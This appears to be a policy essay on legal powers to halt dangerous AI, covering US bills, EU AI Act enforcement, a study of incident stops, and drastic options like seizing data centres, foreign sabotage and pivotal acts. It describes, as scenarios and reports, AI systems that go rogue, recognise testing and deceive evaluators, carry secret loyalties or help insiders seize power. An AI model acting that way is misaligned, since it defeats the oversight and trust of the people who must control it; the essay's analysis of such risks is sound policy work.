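Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model, and say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. A licensing law keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, whereas Anthropic's draft would leave the model available while officials gather evidence and a judge considers it. Keeping the model off the market is safer if it is dangerous but wasteful if it isn't, and an agency that dislikes a company could easily hurt it by delaying approval. Requiring approval before release would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face breach, since the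 model was still in testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Officials would then no longer have to rely on what a developer and its paid evaluator chose to tell them, which is the weakness in Anthropic's draft. The act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

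The European Union already has such a power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93 of the act, it can then request that the provider correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, the same amount it would owe after thirty days of defying an order under the Kill Switch Act.

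The Commission can act without a judge's permission or a declared emergency. The provider can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, but a challenge does not automatically suspend them. Article 93 sets no time limit and does not require the danger to be imminent. In these respects the Commission has more freedom than any American official would have under the FRONTIER Act. But its reach is smaller, because a model it removes from the European market can keep running elsewhere.

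### Where the American proposals stand

Anthropic's draft has no sponsor in Congress, and California's proposals are only recommendations. The Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, wants it passed before this Congress ends in January. The bill has some Republican support beyond Moran. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he favoured a kill switch for models that "go rogue."

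LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill in Guthrie's own committee. The July version would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would keep stronger state laws, but had not published the text by the end of the month. Any bill not passed by January will have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses.

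### What has stopped harmful AI so far

Perez tried to find out how often anyone stops an AI system that is doing harm. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately code the remaining 1,400. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. He settled their disagreements by fixed rules and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

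In 972 of the 1,213 incidents that remained, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 cases, agencies or other executive bodies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A built-in technical cutoff worked in only 32. In the best-known order, the Federal Aviation Administration used an existing power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, on preliminary evidence after two fatal crashes.

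Perez judged that in 632 of the 972 cases, a stop was possible but nobody had the means or the authority to carry it out. Of these, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. In the other 340 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not.

The 80 percent figure depends on what Perez counts as a stop. He excludes withdrawals that come after the harm is complete, so a car crash that lasts two seconds is recorded as a case with no stop, regardless of what the regulator does afterward. The database also includes only publicly reported incidents. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of cases, but on what could have stopped it in only about 60 percent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, these results scored 0.46 and 0.32. Perez checked 24 cases on which the models agreed and corrected five. Errors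 of this size should not change the broad finding that stops are rare, but the division between legal and technical gaps is much less certain.

That division also changes with the type of system. For informational, economic and societal harms, such as courts' use of an inaccurate program to predict reoffending, the main gap was in the law. For physical harms and for agents that act with little supervision, the gap was usually in the technology. Congress is considering a kill switch because of runaway agents, so the study supports the first part of Lieu's bill, the duty to maintain a working shutdown mechanism, more than the second, since a secretary's order achieves nothing if the company cannot carry it out.

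Perez also surveyed forty laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may start again. The Kill Switch Act covers preservation but not restarting, which the FRONTIER Act addresses by setting conditions for lifting an order. Perez would add an emergency power to order a halt through infrastructure, such as a cloud provider, if the developer cannot or will not stop its own system.

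### Emergency powers before an emergency

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. The declaration had no legal effect because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders was promoting his bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The bill has been in a Senate committee since September.

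A president who declared a national emergency could use more than 130 standby powers, according to a count cited in Healy's (2024) Senate testimony. Few would help much against a dangerous American model. Even the International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers mainly foreign threats, though a president might try to stretch it again.

Kevin Frazier objects to the whole trend. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of catastrophic AI may normalize state and federal officials' use of emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Recent practice gives him some support. Goitein (2025) reports in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, almost all of them to get around Congress on matters such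 as energy, tariffs and immigration. A predicted catastrophe is also hard to disprove, because if officials shut down a model and nothing happens, they can say that the shutdown worked.

The objection applies most directly to Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, which let the government act on a forecast. The Kill Switch Act avoids it because its powers apply only after an incident, but that may be too late for the worst dangers. Anyone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously has to accept some power to act on a prediction, so the dispute is over how much evidence officials need and who checks it.

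Supporters of legislation reply that without a statute, governments improvise. Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, as quoted in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. Perez observes that neither of the summer's two stops, of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's agents, relied on a law designed for AI. The federal government is still improvising while bills that would require safety audits wait in Congress. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

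This reply holds only to the extent that the statute displaces the improvised methods. Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, although an official could avoid that limit by giving a different reason, such as foreign military use. The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a new power but has no such clause, so the Commerce Department could still send another letter like the one in June.

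## Drastic measures against AI that no proposed law would allow

The bills before Congress would let officials order an AI company to stop a dangerous model. None would let an official seize a data centre by force, let the government attack one abroad, or let a company disable its competitors' systems. Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction have argued in print about whether governments or companies should ever do such things. Gross and Dershowitz proposed their designs without AI in mind, so applying them to these acts requires inference.

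### Seizing a data centre at home

Suppose engineers at an AI company tell a senior federal official that a new system is close to escaping their control. The company's managers disagree and refuse to pause it. The official has no legal power to intervene, but sends armed officers to take over the data centre.

Under a warrant system, the official would have to persuade a judge first. American judges can already let the police seize property used in a crime, but running a risky AI system is not a crime, so Congress would have to create a new kind of warrant. The judge would also need evidence that may not exist. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a system behaves like a helpful assistant but can recognize when people are testing it. Its evaluators do not believe they could tell if it was lying, so a judge could not find out from their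 testimony.

An emergency statute would have to specify which officials may seize a data centre and what event allows them to do so. It would also have to specify who runs the data centre afterwards and who compensates its other customers, such as a hospital that might keep its records on the same machines.

Under Gross's model, the official could act at once, then confess and wait for the public's verdict. President Harry Truman did part of this in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He reported the seizure to Congress and promised to accept its decision, but Congress did nothing. The Supreme Court ruled against him about eight weeks later, and he gave the mills back. But he never admitted to breaking the law, because he claimed that the president already had the power to seize the mills.

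Personal liability would also work badly at this scale. Captain Little owed $8,504 for the *Flying Fish*. If seizing a data centre cost its owner $10 million a day, an official who held it for 30 days would owe $300 million. The first day would bankrupt almost anyone, so the official would have no financial reason to return the data centre after that. A legislature would also find it hard to make one person pay that debt, even if it disapproved of the seizure.

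### Sabotage or a strike abroad

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. They want an international ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that if a state pursues superintelligence anyway, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required." They want governments to say so in advance so that nobody miscalculates. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

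States might sabotage AI projects even without a ban. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state whose rival is close to superintelligence will fear for its survival, whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. They say that state will therefore try to disable the rival's project, and that if every state expects this, none will start such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The possible responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then attacks on buildings, though they think attacks on buildings would probably be unnecessary.

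This kind of deterrence is almost the reverse of what Gross proposes, which is no permission in advance and full disclosure afterwards. The deterrence works only if each side knows that the other is ready to commit sabotage, so the policy has to be public, but many of the individual acts would be secret. Hendrycks and colleagues see it as an advantage that some of these acts leave few signs and do little diplomatic damage.

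The deterrent may also be fragile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and could sabotage them. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack.

American law already allows some drastic measures. A president can order secret sabotage abroad by signing a written finding and informing the intelligence committees of Congress, or in extraordinary cases only eight senior members. Those informed can object but cannot veto the operation. The president may not authorize anything that violates the Constitution or an American statute, but the law on covert action does not forbid violating international law, so sabotage can be legal under American law even if it is illegal almost everywhere else.

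The nearest thing to a warrant under international law is a United Nations Security Council resolution. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, and they include the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are. So the Council could not authorize a strike on either country without that country's agreement.

The equivalent of an emergency statute would be a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, though they admit that the political will for it does not yet exist. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs. If a member had "credible evidence" that anyone was building superintelligence or was about to, it could take necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions," including cyberattacks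 and military strikes. It could do so only as a last resort, and would have to try sanctions and similar measures first unless there was no time. It would also have to publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and an executive council would review the action afterwards.

At first the council would consist of the United States and China, so a country that carried out a strike might help to judge it. The draft also permits action against states that never signed. A treaty cannot take away those states' rights, so Scher and colleagues appeal to self-defence, which they argue may require acting first.

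### Force that other states forgave

Under Gross's model, a government's own public would judge its attack on a foreign data centre, but that public would not have suffered the attack and might welcome it.

Westbrook (2019), in *Legality and Morality in International Law*, proposes that other states take the public's place. Her examples are two attacks on Syria after reports that its government had used chemical weapons on civilians. The United States carried out the first in April 2017, and the United States, Britain and France carried out the second a year later. The Security Council had not authorized either attack, and neither was a response to an armed attack on the states that carried it out, so most international lawyers considered both illegal. Many governments approved anyway. In 2018, only Britain claimed that the attack was lawful, but 35 states, including the United States and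 France, expressed political support, as did NATO. Another 23 states and the African Union took no side, and 12 states called the attack unlawful.

Most of the supporters avoided the legal question, which Westbrook takes as a sign that they wanted to excuse one act without changing the rule. She cites the German lawyer Bruno Simma, who made a similar argument about Kosovo. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without the UN Security Council's approval, to stop attacks on ethnic Albanians. Two days after the bombing began, the Council voted 12 to 3 against a Russian resolution condemning it, and an independent commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate. Simma thought it was better to leave such an act outside the law than to write a new rule just to do the right thing in a single case.

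The comparison with Gross's model is helpful but overstates the similarity. Gross requires those who break the law to admit it, and none of the three governments that attacked Syria did. Many of the states that forgave them were their allies, and most of the UN's 193 members appear in none of the three groups. The attackers also risked little. Westbrook argues that they expected to have to defend themselves at the Security Council, which gave them a reason not to act, but all three could veto any penalty there.

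An attack on an AI project would also be harder to excuse than one on Syria, where people had already died and inspectors could look for traces of gas. A government that bombed a data centre would be asking other states to forgive an attack meant to prevent something that had never happened anywhere.

### A company or researcher acting alone

A "pivotal act," a term popularized by Yudkowsky, is a single large action that permanently changes the course of AI development. In the most disputed version, the first team to build a safe and very capable AI uses it to shut down every other project by force. Supporters argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, and that even if the first team is careful, a less careful one will follow unless someone stops it.

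Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepted both premises in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) but rejected the conclusion. He argued that a company with such a system, or even an earlier one, could demonstrate it to influential outsiders who had not believed it was possible, and they could then help regulate the technology. Critch also thought the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. Competitors who learned of it would fear for their property and even their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and those people would be under pressure to use their power before someone took it away.

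Critch thought that humanity should have ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AI system loose on the internet, but that AI companies should not be the ones to build them. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested that many people and institutions could together change the world's direction with less extreme risks than a single act.

One reader replied that people who favour pivotal acts have considered institutions and expect them to fail, and that it is no use assigning the job to the United Nations if nobody can persuade it to care. This objection was strong in 2022 but is weaker now, at least within one country, because the US government acted on Amazon's report about Fable in June 2026. The case also shows the limits of Critch's alternative, since officials may act on weak evidence and no government can regulate the whole world.

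None of the three legal designs fits a private actor well. A judge could hardly authorize one company to attack others, and a statute that did so would give that company a public power. Gross's model does not apply at all, because his chapter *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility* concerns public officials, who can lose their office. A researcher who disabled other people's systems and then confessed would be an ordinary defendant.

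The researcher might still plead necessity. Courts have long excused people who, like the man in Locke's example, destroyed a building to stop a spreading fire. But the courts expect the danger to be imminent and visible to others, as a fire is.

The number of people who might act is another reason to leave private actors out. Suppose 100 researchers could each carry out such an act, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is necessary. The chance that at least one acts is 63 percent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It affects officials and governments too, but far fewer of them are in a position to act.

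### Judging a disaster that did not happen

In the ticking-bomb story, the police can show the public a bomb, but an official who stops a dangerous AI system may have no such evidence. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that the system would have caused a disaster, and that seizing it would prevent a real disaster four times out of five. If no disaster follows, a careful observer should lower the chance that the danger was real from 10 percent to about 8 percent (0.08 ÷ 0.98), so even a successful seizure makes the official look slightly more likely to have been mistaken.

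The public could ask instead whether the official's estimate of the risk was reasonable. Scher and colleagues consider a 10 percent risk of extinction unacceptable. If they are right, an official who acts at exactly that level of risk is justified every time, but nine times out of ten will have prevented nothing. Voters would have to forgive those nine acts as well as the one that was needed. Experts might not help them decide, because scientists may not agree about these dangers until an emergency is very close, as Wasil and colleagues warn.

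Israel's attack on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 shows how long such a judgment can take. Israel acknowledged the bombing and called it self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it and declared Iraq entitled to redress, which Israel never paid. After the Gulf War of 1991, many American officials were glad that Israel had done it. If states are the judges, they first refused to ratify the attack and then informally changed their minds. It is still unclear which verdict was correct, because historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or drove the programme into secret sites and sped it up.

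An official can preserve better evidence by seizing a system and keeping its weights and records than by destroying it. Independent experts could then test it, although the system in Wasil and colleagues' scenario might deceive them as well.

### Secrecy and an emergency without an end

Voters cannot judge sabotage they don't know about. Security experts discovered Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, in 2010. Reporters have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has formally acknowledged it. Under Gross's model, Stuxnet's creators would have remained liable, but secrecy has protected them. The MIRI draft treaty would allow the same delay, because it lets a state publish its statement "as soon as security permits" and sets no deadline.

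Some secrecy would be reasonable, because a full account of how a government disabled an AI project, or of what the system could do, might help the next group build a similar system or protect it. Officials could give the details to a small committee and tell the public only that the act took place. The committee could check the evidence, but its approval would not be the public verdict Gross has in mind.

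Gross also assumes that the crisis will end before the public gives its verdict. The danger from a bomb ends when someone defuses it, but the danger from AI might last as long as people know how to build it. Scher and colleagues expect their halt to last for decades, if necessary. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider a plan for leaders who act only after AI has done substantial harm. The leaders would first respond to the immediate emergency, then set up worldwide monitoring of computing power. By the time the public was asked to ratify the emergency response, it would still be afraid and already living under the monitoring.

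Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but they argue that limited oversight now could make harsher intrusion unnecessary later. This is a good reason to legislate early, though it leaves open when the measures should end. Under the draft treaty, a strike or blockade has to end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, the target verifiably gives up its chips, or the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed. The ban and the monitoring would continue after an attack on any one site ended.

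### Acts that nobody can undo

Congress could repay Jackson's fine and Lincoln's prisoners could go home, but if a government bombs a data centre and the other side retaliates, a later vote of disapproval will not stop the war. The airstrikes that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents hit Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, whereas the countries closest to superintelligence have them. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

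The best argument for drastic action is that doing nothing may also be irreversible, because nobody could correct the mistake after human extinction. But this argument applies to any threat of extinction, however unlikely, unless the law sets a minimum probability, as it would have to for torture warrants. Gross leaves the threshold to the official's fear of being wrong, but an official who expects extinction will have little fear of prison.

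### When the person on trial controls the AI

People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. They worry about systems that obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with sole access to the most powerful models. In Seoul in 2024, the National Assembly had time to vote because soldiers were reluctant to carry out Yoon's orders, which machines loyal to him would have carried out without hesitation.

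An official who seizes a data centre and switches off its AI system gains no power and can still stand trial, but one who keeps the system running, perhaps to guard against other AI, may soon be beyond the reach of any court. Both could sincerely give the same explanation on the first day. Gross's model treats the two acts alike as long as the official confesses, but a confession means little once nobody can enforce the verdict.

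The problem is worst for the pivotal act, because a company that succeeded would be the only one left with advanced AI. It could promise to submit to the public's judgment, but keeping that promise would be voluntary. The public might also approve without being threatened. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the AI system helps its allies inside the company come up with persuasive reasons why they should have power. A company could use a similar system to win a referendum on its own conduct. Gross allows the people to ratify anything but offers no way to tell whether their consent was manipulated.

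### Would a law do better?

Emergency statutes depend on someone having described the danger in advance. The MIRI draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. If their methods became three times as efficient every year, a run just under the limit would, after three years, match one that takes 27 times as much computing today. The draft would therefore restrict research on more efficient methods and let a technical body change the limits. That body would need members who noticed new dangers quickly and could agree on a response.

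Drafters can use broad wording instead, but then it is unclear what the law covers. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) points out that 35 American state constitutions have clauses, written during the Cold War, to keep the government running after a catastrophe. Legislatures have rarely used them, so courts have never settled what triggers them. During an AI emergency, a state's lawyers could disagree about whether it has emergency powers at all.

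Delay is a problem even in procedures designed for speed. Under the draft treaty, a country suspected of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The whole executive council must agree to an inspection, and the country then has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that five days may be too long. The consensus requirement is a bigger weakness, because the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres.

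Preparation would help with both knowledge and time. Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government place auditors inside AI companies, agree in advance on the warning signs that would activate its plans, and hold regular drills. A judge or minister could then start from an auditor's record instead of a company's assurances. This would help most with dangers that develop over weeks inside a company the auditors know, but it would not help with a project that nobody has found.

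A legal power to seize AI systems would carry the same danger of a coup as an illegal seizure. A president who wanted control of the most capable models could declare an emergency and lawfully order soldiers to seize them. A leader could exaggerate an AI threat more easily than a military one, since so few people could check it. A statute could reduce the risk by letting officials switch a system off but never use it, and by dividing control among more than one institution. Soldiers, engineers and judges would then know when an order had gone too far, but the rule would protect the public only as long as carrying out the order still required people.
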